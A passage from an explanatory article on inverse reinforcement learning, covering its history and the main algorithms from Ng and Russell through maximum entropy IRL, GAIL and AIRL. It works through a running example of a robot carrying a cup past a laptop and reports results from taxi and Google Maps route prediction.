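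IRL did not begin as an answer to this problem. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) brought the idea to machine learning. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list scientific uses that Ng and Russell had in mind, such as modelling how bees forage or how songbirds sing. The connection with human values came later. By 2018, the article in The Gradient presented IRL as a possible step towards machines that can reason about people's values, and the Toronto course now teaches value alignment in the same week as IRL.

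### Expert time and robot time

Inferring a reward requires the robot to practise. Barnes describes the usual procedure as a loop. The learner trains a policy on its current guess at the reward, compares the resulting behaviour with the demonstrations, adjusts the guess and starts again. Each pass contains a reinforcement learning problem, so the developer needs a method that can solve it, and either a good simulator or a robot that can withstand many failed attempts.

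Swamy and colleagues (2023) call this counter-intuitive because it turns the fairly easy problem of imitating someone into a hard problem that the learner has to solve repeatedly. They prove that in the worst case the number of interactions grows as |A|ᵀ, where |A| is the number of available actions and T is the horizon. With three actions and 20 steps, that is about 3.5 billion interactions. The number grows this quickly because the learner has to explore. If only one long sequence of actions leads to a good outcome, a learner that starts from scratch may have to try most of the others first.

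Many problems are far easier than that. A robot with a known map and a fast planner, like the off-road vehicles, can solve each round by calculation. Swamy and colleagues also reduce exploration by starting some of the learner's attempts from states that the expert visited. Without such help, the 2008 method is reasonable only for small problems, according to Shkurti's slides, because it needs known dynamics and a full solution in every round.

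IRL needs less of the expert's time than DAgger but more practice by the robot. In the kart experiment, DAgger needed a person's steering labels for every round of training. An IRL learner would have needed no labels after the initial demonstrations, but it would have had to drive for an unknown number of laps, presumably falling off the track along the way. In a video game, this is clearly a good trade. With a physical arm and a full cup, the robot's practice also takes up human time, because somebody has to refill the cup and wipe the desk after each failure.

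### The order of invention and the order of teaching

IRL came before DAgger, so "next step" does not describe the order in which researchers developed them. Kalman posed an early version of the IRL problem for linear controllers in 1964 and solved it for systems with one input and one output. Economists worked on a similar problem under the name "structural estimation". Russell's short paper followed in 1998, Ng and Russell's algorithms in 2000, and Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning in 2004. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell first circulated DAgger in 2010 and presented it at a conference in 2011.

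Bagnell's 2015 introduction to the field presents DAgger first and inverse optimal control second, the reverse of the order in which he took them up. He worked with Nathan Ratliff on learning cost functions in 2006 and with Ziebart on the taxi routes in 2008, so he had been inferring rewards for several years before he helped to invent DAgger.

University courses often do the same. The Georgia Tech syllabus for *Interactive Robot Learning* (Gombolay, 2026) covers cloning and DAgger in one class on 27 August and IRL on 1 and 3 September. Students therefore read the 2011 DAgger paper one class before Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper. The Carnegie Mellon course *Algorithmic Foundations of Interactive Learning* (2025) also lists behaviour cloning, DAgger and inverse RL in that order. The survey by Osa and colleagues puts its chapter on cloning before the one on IRL.

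This order makes sense for teaching. Cloning needs only supervised learning, which students already know, and DAgger adds a loop around it. IRL also requires reinforcement learning, and is meant to recover the purpose behind the actions. But the order is a convention that not every teacher follows. Barnes starts with IRL, as a way for robots to understand people's objectives, and then covers cloning and DAgger.

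## How can a reward be worked out from behaviour?

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) write out the two-step derivation of Ng and Russell's test for a known policy, (P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0. Let v be the column vector of state values, where a state's value is the discounted reward the robot collects from that state onward if it behaves like the expert.

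1. A state's value is its own reward plus γ times the average value of the state that follows, so v = R + γPv. Solving for v gives v = (I − γP)⁻¹R.
2. The expert's action is the best choice if no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states. That means Pv ≥ Pₐv for every other action a. Putting the formula for v into this inequality gives the test.

Any constant reward passes the test, including zero. If every state gives a reward of 5, every state is worth 5/(1 − γ), so it makes no difference where an action leads.

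### A linear programme that rules out zero

To exclude such answers, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns the search into an optimization problem:

maximize Σ [value after the expert's action − value after the best other action] − λ Σ |R(s)|

Both sums run over all the states. The first is the margin by which the expert's choices beat the best alternatives. The second is a penalty that favours rewards with few non-zero entries, and the developer sets its strength, λ. The reward has to pass the test, and every R(s) must lie within a fixed range from −R_max to R_max. Without this range, the first sum would have no maximum, because doubling every reward doubles the margin.

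The whole problem can be written with linear expressions and inequalities, which makes it a linear programme. Standard software solves linear programmes reliably and can't get stuck on a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

In the cup example, suppose we ignore the two stray trips and treat "take B" as the person's policy. Without discounting, B beats A by 2d − 2c and C by 2c, so the test requires 0 ≤ c ≤ d. If neither c nor d may exceed 1, the smaller of the two gaps is largest at c = 0.5 and d = 1, where B beats both A and C by 1. The penalty there is 1.5λ, so when λ is above 2/3, the penalty outweighs the margin and the best answer is again a reward of zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists and recommend a λ just below it, which gives the simplest reward that isn't zero.

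They also tried the programme on a 16-by-16 grid, where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction, and it took 1.65 seconds. The policy for the recovered reward matched the expert's in 94% of squares, and the recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would be a perfect match up to scale). The heuristics therefore didn't find quite the right reward, even with the expert's complete policy and exact dynamics.

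In the cup example, the answer d = 2c comes from the preference for a large margin. The only fact it uses from the recordings is that B is the usual route, so the programme would give the same costs if the person had taken A twice and C never.

A worse problem arises when an animal or a person pursues one subgoal after another. The recorded choices may conflict, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the programme is then likely to return zero. Their remedy is to cut the recording into pieces, one for each subgoal, and fit a separate reward to each.

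### Matching the expert's averages

Ng and Russell used a loop for experts known only through recordings. According to The Gradient, the learner keeps a list of policies, starting with a random one. In each round it chooses reward weights that make the expert outscore the listed policies by as much as possible, finds the best policy for those weights by ordinary RL, and adds that policy to the list. The loop ends after a large number of rounds, with no rule for telling when the result is good enough.

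Abbeel and Ng supplied such a rule in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They looked for a policy π whose average feature totals μ(π), called its feature expectations, match the expert's, rather than trying to identify the reward.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights θ, the learner's reward falls short of the expert's by θ · (μ(expert) − μ(π)), where μ lists the feature averages for each policy. This shortfall is at most the length of θ times the distance between the two lists. If θ has length at most 1 and the distance is at most ε, the learner's reward is within ε of the expert's. This holds for every such θ, so the guarantee doesn't require knowing the expert's actual weights.

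The simpler of the paper's two algorithms works like this:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Subtract the learner's current averages from the expert's, and use the differences as reward weights.
3. Find the best policy for those weights.
4. Mix it with the earlier policies in the proportion that brings the averages closest to the expert's. (To follow a mixture, the robot picks one policy at random before each attempt and keeps to it.)
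5. Stop when the remaining distance is at most ε. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The person with the cup averages 6 steps, 0.2 of them beside the laptop. The two rounds below start with a robot that always takes A.

| Round | Weights (steps, laptop) | Best route | Mixture so far | Average features | Distance from the person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | none | A | A 100% | 4, 2 | 2.69 |
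| 1 | 2, −1.8 | C | A 42%, C 58% | 6.32, 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 2 | −0.32, −0.64 | B | A 9%, B 79%, C 12% | 6.07, 0.17 | 0.07 |

If the person's real costs are c = 1 and d = 3, the final mixture costs 6.59 per trip, compared with the person's 6.6. If d is only 0.5, the mixture costs 6.15 and the person's trips cost 6.1, so the robot does about as well as the person in both cases.

The weights in the table aren't estimates of anybody's preferences, though. Each set only gives the direction of the remaining gap. The weights in round 1 reward long routes, and a third round would start from about (−0.07, 0.03), which would reward the robot for being near the laptop. The mixture also reproduces the person's stray trips, which a household probably wouldn't want. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a developer could instead look through the policies and choose one, since at least one of them must do nearly as well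 as the expert.

They prove that the loop stops. With k features, the number of rounds grows roughly as k/((1 − γ)²ε²), apart from a logarithmic factor. The expert's averages also have to come from a limited number of recordings, and for a success probability of 1 − δ it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

of them. Neither bound contains the number of states, so a huge map with few features is no harder in this respect than a small one. However, the second bound is very cautious. With 64 features, γ = 0.99 and a maximum total reward of 100, coming within 5 points of the expert with 95% probability would require about 400,000 demonstrations.

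Abbeel and Ng's own experiment with those values of k and γ needed only a few. They used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16. About a tenth of the regions carried a reward, and each region had its own feature. The agent could move in four directions, but 30% of moves failed and sent it somewhere random. The comparison included three ways of copying the expert:

- repeat the expert's action in any square where the expert had been seen, and move at random elsewhere
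- in each region, choose actions with the frequencies the expert showed there
- in each region, always choose the expert's most frequent action

IRL came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than any of the three copiers. The two region-based copiers never reached that level, because a single rule for all 256 squares in a region can't represent the expert's policy. When Abbeel and Ng gave the IRL learner the locations of the rewarded regions in advance, it needed even fewer demonstrations.

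This supports the claim that restricting the reward to a small family reduces the data needed, but the conditions were favourable. The features were exactly the regions the researchers had used to build the reward, and the learner could plan with the true dynamics. None of the copying methods was a strong baseline either, since a modern cloned policy would at least generalize from one square to its neighbours.

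The second experiment used a driving simulator in which the car travelled at 56 miles per hour, faster than all other traffic. It could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. The 15 features recorded its lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One researcher demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, some deliberately terrible. After 30 rounds for each style, the researchers picked a policy by inspection.

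| Style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learner | Weight on collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nice: avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, swerving off the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

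The weights have the expected signs, and the driver who ignores other cars gets a weight close to zero. Abbeel and Ng note that their theory doesn't guarantee sensible weights. They had no true reward for comparison, so their evidence is that the averages match and the videos look right.

### Probabilities for rewards

A list of policies gives a developer little information about what the person cares about or how certain to be about it. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) therefore calculates a probability for every possible reward.

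They start from a *prior*, which describes how plausible each reward R is before anyone has watched the expert. They then need a *likelihood*, the probability that an expert with reward R would act as the recordings show. For a single action a in state s it is

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q*(s, a, R)) / Σ_b exp(α Q*(s, b, R))

Q*(s, a, R) is the total reward from taking a now and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum in the denominator runs over the available actions b. A higher α means more confidence in the expert. At α = 0 the expert chooses at random, and at a very large α the expert almost always takes the best action. The *posterior*, the probability of each reward given the recordings, is the prior multiplied by the likelihoods of all the recorded actions, then rescaled so that the total is 1.

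For the cup, suppose that c = 1 and α = 1, and that d is 1, 2 or 3, all equally plausible at first. After ten trips (one along A, eight along B, one along C), the posterior is 3% for d = 1, 72% for d = 2 and 25% for d = 3, so ten trips don't settle the value of d. If someone who knew how people treat laptops had started out considering d = 3 three times as plausible as either alternative, the same trips would give 47% for d = 2 and 51% for d = 3.

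The prior can encode such knowledge. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, for tasks in which most states don't matter, and a prior with peaks at both ends of the reward range for tasks with a few valuable goals. They prove that when the expert's policy is optimal and completely known, Ng and Russell's programme gives the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. The programme's penalty on non-zero rewards, which had looked like a rule of thumb, is therefore an assumption about which rewards are common. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that most earlier IRL algorithms can be written as a search for the most probable reward.

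A robot still has to act on one policy. The policy with the highest average total reward over the posterior is the optimal policy for the mean reward, because a policy's total is a weighted sum of the rewards. In the three-value example, the mean of d is about 2.2, so the robot takes B.

The posterior mean is hard to calculate when thousands of states each have an unknown reward. The paper's algorithm, PolicyWalk, estimates it with a random walk through the possible reward functions. At each step it proposes a small change to the current reward function and checks whether the current policy is still optimal. If not, it updates the policy, which usually takes only a few steps of calculation. It always accepts a change that makes the reward function more probable, and sometimes accepts one that makes it less probable. The average of the reward functions along the walk approximates the mean.

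Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. Their experts were two imperfect programs, one that had stopped learning before it reached the optimum and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were closer to the true reward than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and led to better policies. This is a fair test of tolerance for mistakes, but simulated experts make more regular mistakes than people do. Computing time also remained a concern. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes another sampler, ValueWalk, and uses PolicyWalk as one of its baselines.

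### Comparing whole routes

The likelihood above compares actions one at a time, so the probability of a route can depend on where the roads fork as well as on how good the route is. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three equally good routes between two places. At the first fork, one road goes straight to the destination and the other later splits into two. The model gives each road at the fork 50%, so the direct route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. On the return trip, the fork comes in a different place and the percentages change, although the routes are still equally good. A learner that infers preferences from such a model could mistake an effect of the street layout for a driver's preference.

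Ziebart and colleagues assign probabilities to whole routes instead. They keep Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the average features match the expert's. Many distributions over routes can satisfy it, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P log P, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The result favours a route over another only as far as matching the averages requires. Solving this constrained problem with calculus gives log P = θ · f plus a constant, or

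P(route) = exp(θ · f) / Z(θ)

where f lists the route's total features and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all the routes. Routes with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7.

The remaining task is to find the weights that make the recordings most probable. The average log-probability of the recorded routes is θ · f̃ − log Z(θ), where f̃ is the expert's average features. The slope of log Z(θ) is the average features that the model itself predicts, so the gradient is

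expert's average features − model's average features

A feature's weight goes up if the expert's routes contain more of it than the model predicts, and down if they contain less. At the best weights, the expert's average for each feature equals the model's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here too. When the dynamics are deterministic, the objective has a single peak, so gradient ascent can't get stuck on a lower one. Ziebart and colleagues warn that the objectives of action-by-action models may have several peaks.

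### The cup, solved

With the two features "steps" and "steps beside the laptop", the weights are θ = (−c, −d). Start from a guess of (−1, −1).

1. Routes A and B both total −6 and C totals −8. The exponentials are in the proportion 1 : 1 : 0.14, which gives probabilities of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06.
2. Under these probabilities the model averages 5.19 steps and 0.94 steps beside the laptop. The person averages 6.0 and 0.2.
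3. The gradient is (6.0 − 5.19, 0.2 − 0.94) = (0.81, −0.74). The model's routes are too short and too close to the laptop.
4. A step of size 0.5 along the gradient changes the weights to about (−0.60, −1.37). The probability of B rises from 0.47 to about 0.66, while A falls to 0.14.

Repeating this brings the weights to about (−1.04, −2.08), where the model gives A, B and C the same frequencies as the person: 10%, 80% and 10%. The extra penalty for a step beside the laptop is twice the penalty for an ordinary step.

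With only three routes, there are also direct formulas for c and d. If n_A, n_B and n_C are the numbers of trips along each route, then c = ½ log(n_B/n_C) and d = c + ½ log(n_B/n_A). Routes A and C happen to be equally rare, so the estimate is d = 2c. The margin method gives the same estimate, but here it comes from the data.

Suppose someone blocks B and C and opens a new route D, with 5 steps, one of them beside the laptop. D's total reward is −7.28 and A's is −8.32, so the model predicts that the person will take D about 74% of the time and A about 26%. A robot that plans with this reward takes D. The cloned policy learned probabilities for A, B and C, and has none for D.

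The answer rests on very little data, though. If one of the eight trips along B had gone along A instead, the ratio of d to c would drop from 2 to about 1.6, and the preference for D to 65%. If the person had never taken A, no finite d would fit best, since a higher d would always make the recordings more probable. A perfectly consistent expert's behaviour therefore gives less information about the size of the penalties than that of an expert who occasionally slips. A prior or a penalty on large weights would keep the best-fitting d finite.

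A real arm would also need more than two features. Course slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe almost the same task, in which a robot had to hold a cup upright and keep it from passing above electronics. The researchers gave it about 95 hand-made features, including distances to objects, the angle of the gripper, and whether an object was electronic.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

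The number of routes through a city grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can list them all. Ziebart and colleagues instead calculate the model's feature averages in two passes over the map. The backward pass starts at the destination and calculates, for each road segment, the sum of exp(reward) over all routes from there to the destination. Comparing these sums at a junction gives the probability of each turn. The forward pass starts at the origin and uses these probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each segment. Multiplying each segment's expected visits by its features, then adding up the results, gives the averages.

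Their data came from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, and covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. About 30% of the roughly 13,000 trips were too short, too roundabout or too noisy to use. The researchers trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing. Each model predicted the route of a test trip from its origin and destination. To save time, the researchers restricted the maximum entropy model to a set of reasonably good routes.

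One alternative, maximum margin planning, searches for costs that make the driver's route better than every other route by a margin. This works badly if no single set of costs makes the observed routes clearly best.

| Model | Average share of distance predicted | Trips at least 90% right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action model, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
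| Action-by-action model, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvements are statistically significant. But predicting the fastest route already gets most of the distance right, and comparing routes instead of actions adds about one percentage point. The comparison also didn't include a cloned policy, so it can help in choosing a reward model but doesn't show whether to infer a reward at all.

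Ziebart and colleagues could also use the model in reverse, to infer a driver's destination from the route so far. If a taxi has headed west for several blocks, an eastern destination is improbable, because driving west would be an inefficient way to start the trip. A table of copied turns can't easily support this inference.

Road networks suit the method because taking a turn always leads to the same road. When actions have random results, Ziebart and colleagues have to approximate by assuming that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. A later version, described in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), avoids this assumption by making each choice depend only on what has happened so far.

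### Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) applied the same ideas to the Google Maps road network, which has about 200 million states. They trained on 110 million routes from a two-week period, and the final model took 1.4 GPU-years of computing.

At the scale of Google Maps, a separate policy table for each destination would mean about 200 million tables, whereas one learned reward works for every destination. Barnes (2023) explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that Google can calculate the reward of every road segment once, store the results, and answer each request with a fast search for the best path.

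The team found that three of the earlier approaches differ mainly in how many steps ahead they model the driver as choosing at random, with better routes more likely. Maximum entropy models random choices all the way to the destination. The Bayesian model uses one random step followed by the best route, and maximum margin planning uses the best route from the start. The team's method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), makes the number of random steps adjustable. With ten, it produced the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy.

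The table shows how often the predicted route exactly matched the driver's in tests in nine metropolitan areas. The "linear" reward is a weighted sum of features such as travel time, distance and road surface. The "large" reward adds a neural network and a separate adjustable number for each road segment.

| Method | Linear reward | Large reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 46.8% |
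| Bayesian | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| RHIP | 45.5% | 50.3% |

For comparison, choosing the fastest route was right 40.3% of the time, and adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.7%. With a linear reward, maximum margin planning did no better than the hand-tuned version. The Bayesian and maximum entropy models performed equally well, so this test didn't reproduce the maximum entropy model's advantage that Ziebart and colleagues had measured in Pittsburgh. Switching to the large reward added almost five percentage points, much more than switching between those two models and RHIP.

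The worldwide share of exact matches for car trips rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, which Barnes and colleagues report as a relative gain of 15.9%. For scooters and other two-wheelers they report a gain of 24.1%, but that figure covers only the test areas because they had no worldwide data for them. They also mention improvements in live experiments with users but give no numbers.

This is strong evidence that inferred rewards can be useful on a large scale, but it is less clear that they capture what drivers want. The large reward has 360 million parameters, far from the succinct description of a task that Ng and Russell had in mind. Barnes and colleagues trained a separate reward for each region, and rewards from one region predicted routes less well in others. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, so some drivers were presumably following Google's earlier suggestions.

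Some of those parameters correct errors in the map. One road in Nottingham had a large gate, so Google's data marked it as private and the app sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. But the gate was almost never closed, and people regularly drove through. Training gave that road segment a large positive adjustment, which changed the recommended route. The drivers had no special liking for the road, but their routes alone would have looked the same if they had.

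## How does reward inference work with camera images and unknown dynamics?

A route planner works from a complete list of road segments, measured features for each, and a known result for every turn, but a robot arm with a camera has none of these. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels is a list of 921,600 numbers, none of which measures how close a cup is to a laptop. Nobody can write down the features whose weights the earlier methods learn.

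The other obstacle is computing the model's term in the maximum entropy gradient, which is an average over every possible trajectory, each weighted by the exponential of its reward. This is manageable when there are only three routes to compare, or when a road map shows where each turn leads. But a robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, and a robot that doesn't know its dynamics can't predict where its actions will lead.

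### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network that calculates a cost from the robot's state. They replaced the average over all trajectories with a weighted average over the ones the robot had tried. If the robot's policy produces trajectory τ with probability q(τ), and the network gives it a total cost c(τ), its weight is

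w(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ)

Dividing by q corrects for the robot having tried some trajectories more often than others. In the cup example, with the starting guess of 1 for both penalties, the exponentials for A, B and C are in the proportion 1 : 1 : 0.14. If the robot's policy takes the three routes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and in ten attempts it takes them five, three and two times, each attempt along A has a weight of 2, each along B 3.3 and each along C 0.7. The routes' totals are 10, 10 and 1.4, which gives 47%, 47% and 6%. This matches the exact calculation, but this method doesn't require knowing that there are only three routes.

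The estimate is unreliable if the robot rarely tries the trajectories that the model considers likely, because a few samples then carry nearly all the weight. The best q is proportional to exp(−c), which nobody knows in advance. Finn and colleagues therefore improve the policy and the cost together:

1. Start with a random controller or one fitted to the demonstrations.
2. Run it for a few attempts and add them to all the earlier ones.
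3. Adjust the network by gradient descent. This lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the sampled trajectories in proportion to their weights.
4. Fit a simple linear model of the dynamics at each time step to the latest attempts. Use it to improve the controller for the new cost, with a limit on how far the controller may change.
5. Return to step 2.

Each round therefore needs only one small improvement to the policy, not a full solution.

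The samples come from a series of controllers, so q has to be the average of the probabilities under all of them. When the batches are small, the demonstrations also have to be added to the sample set. Otherwise the network can keep lowering the demonstrations' cost without limit, since no sample resembles them closely enough to raise it again.

A neural network can learn a cost function without hand-designed features, but it can also overfit to incidental details when it has only a few dozen demonstrations. To reduce this, Finn and colleagues penalized costs whose slope changes abruptly from one time step to the next. They added a second penalty for costs that don't fall steadily during a demonstration, but this one makes sense only for tasks that end in a goal state.

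"Guided Cost Learning" compared its method with two earlier sampling methods on three simulated tasks: steering around obstacles, reaching with a three-link arm, and pushing a peg into a hole ten centimetres deep with a seven-jointed arm. Guided cost learning handled harder tasks than the earlier methods did. Extra samples generally didn't help the earlier methods, which drew all their samples from one fixed distribution.

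The method only partly overcame the problem with images. In one trial, a physical robot had to pour almonds into a cup whose position was available only through the camera. But the cost network used a small set of feature points that a separate network had already extracted from each image. The team also tried to learn costs directly from pixels and failed, because the recordings didn't constrain the cost enough.

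### Imitation as a game

Finn and colleagues found that, on complex tasks, the learned cost often explained the demonstrations only locally. They noted that a developer could keep the policy and discard the cost. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why someone who only wants a policy should learn a cost at all.

Ho and Ermon's argument uses the *occupancy measure* ρ(s, a), the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. A policy's expected total cost is the sum of ρ(s, a) × c(s, a), and no two policies have the same occupancy measure. They proved that if IRL can choose any cost function, with no penalty for complicated ones, then reinforcement learning on the inferred cost reproduces the expert's occupancy measure exactly. Inferring a cost and then optimizing it is therefore an indirect way of matching the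 expert's occupancy measure. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching is coarser because it matches only a few averages.

Exact matching is useless with a finite set of recordings, because the policy would have to avoid every state that happens not to be in them. Ho and Ermon instead minimize a distance between the two occupancy measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which a classifier can estimate from samples. They took this idea from generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images with the help of a classifier that separates real images from generated ones. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the classifier is the *discriminator* D, and D(s, a) is its estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. The objective is

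min over π, max over D: E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

Ho and Ermon define D as the probability that the pair came from the learner, but later papers mostly use the version here. H is the policy's entropy, and λ sets its weight. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in every task but one.

An image generator can improve by following the discriminator's gradient back through the image. A robot can't do this, because the unknown dynamics come between its action and the next state. GAIL therefore uses the discriminator's output as a reward, and reinforcement learning needs only trials to improve on a reward. Each round has three steps:

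1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs.
2. Take a gradient step on D, so that its output rises for the expert's pairs and falls for the learner's.
3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward −log(1 − D) and take one policy step. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy can change at once.

GAIL was tested on simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The experts were programs trained on each task's true reward. The table gives average scores for the smallest number of demonstrations tested on each task.

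| Task | Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | Feature matching | GAIL | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-cheetah (two legs) | 4 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Ant (four legs) | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

Cloning did better on Reacher, in which a small arm moves its tip to a target. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11 and GAIL scored −67, while the expert scored −4.

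These results made GAIL the standard baseline, but the set-up favoured it. Ho and Ermon cut each demonstration down to about 50 state-action pairs. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) repeated the procedure in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* by keeping every twentieth step. They explain that removing steps makes imitation harder and that cloning is competitive with GAIL on full recordings.

The tests also didn't involve a camera. The largest input, for the humanoid, was a list of 376 numbers from the simulator. GAIL had shown that IRL's ideas could work without known dynamics, but not that they could work with images. A decade later, *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold et al., 2026) reported the first IRL method to learn manipulation from scratch on a physical robot using camera images.

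### Why GAIL's discriminator is no use as a reward

For given policies, the best possible discriminator is

D(s, a) = ρ_expert(s, a) / (ρ_expert(s, a) + ρ_learner(s, a))

Suppose the robot with the cup starts by choosing routes A, B and C equally often, while the person chooses them 10%, 80% and 10% of the time. At the counter, D is 0.23 for A, 0.71 for B and 0.23 for C. The reward −log(1 − D) is then 1.22 for B and 0.26 for A and C, so the robot learns to take B more often.

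Once the robot's frequencies match the person's, D is 0.5 for every pair and the reward is 0.69 everywhere. A second robot trained with this saved discriminator would have no reason to avoid the laptop. The discriminator measures the difference between the expert and the current learner, and successful training removes that difference.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward survives. In their method, AIRL, the network being trained is a function f inside the discriminator:

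D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the learner's policy gives to the action, which the program can look up. At equilibrium D is again 0.5 everywhere, but this now requires exp f(s, a) to equal π(a|s), which by then is the expert's policy. So f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, and it keeps this information even though D is constant.

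AIRL trains its policy on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. The policy therefore maximizes the total of f plus its own entropy, as in the maximum entropy model. Fu and colleagues also prove that if the policy is optimal for the current f, the discriminator's gradient equals the maximum entropy gradient. Adversarial training is thus a way to do Ziebart's maximum entropy IRL from samples.

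A reward equal to the expert's log-probabilities still has a flaw, which the cup makes visible. At the counter, f is −2.3 for A, −0.2 for B and −2.3 for C. At every later point it is 0, including the two beside the laptop, because the robot has no choice left to make there. If somebody moved the laptop next to route B, f would still favour B. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two networks:

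f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Adding γh(s′) − h(s) to a reward, where s′ is the state that follows s, never changes which policy is optimal, because the added terms cancel along a trajectory. So h can account for where an action leads, and g can represent the reward for the state itself. After training, the developer keeps g as the learned reward.

Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and the states are sufficiently interconnected. In their simulated tests, a g learned in one maze still led to the goal after the walls had moved. The states in the cup task are not sufficiently interconnected, since each point after the counter has only one successor, and all of route A's penalty could appear in g at the route's first point. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement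 Learning* (2026) describes the split as approximate when the dynamics are random or g may depend on the action.

On ordinary imitation benchmarks with 50 demonstrations, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well.

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discriminator for whole trajectories | 461 | −671 |
| GAIL | 1,359 | 1,643 |
| AIRL, reward may depend on the action | 1,239 | 1,840 |
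| AIRL, reward depends on the state only | 1,089 | 892 |
| Expert | 1,538 | 1,811 |

The first row shows an earlier method that judges a whole trajectory at a time. Fu and colleagues found that its discriminator overfits and gives the policy little to learn from. They conclude from the AIRL results that inferring a reward can be as efficient as imitating directly. But the AIRL version that matched GAIL lets the reward depend on the action. Their guarantee covers only the version whose reward depends on the state alone, which scored about half as much on the half-cheetah.

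### Reusing old trials

All these methods need few demonstrations but a lot of practice. Ho and Ermon's half-cheetah trained for 25 million steps and their humanoid for 75 million. At 20 commands a second, a physical robot would have to move continuously for about two weeks to complete 25 million steps.

GAIL uses each batch of trials for one policy update and then discards it. Kostrikov and colleagues' method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), stores every trial in a replay buffer and trains both the discriminator and the policy from it. The discriminator then compares the expert with a mixture of all the learner's past policies. In principle, each old sample needs a correcting weight, like those in guided cost learning. Kostrikov and colleagues judged such weights hard to estimate and found that DAC works without them. Finn and colleagues had found that omitting the weights spoils the learned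 cost, but this may not matter for DAC because it needs only a good policy. DAC cut the number of interactions by a factor of about ten on average.

The same paper uncovered a bias in the rewards themselves. Different versions of the method turn D into a reward with different formulas:

| Reward formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Side effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −log(1 − D), used in GAIL | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Favours long attempts |
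| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Favours short attempts |
| log D − log(1 − D), used in AIRL | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Favours short attempts early in training, when D is low |

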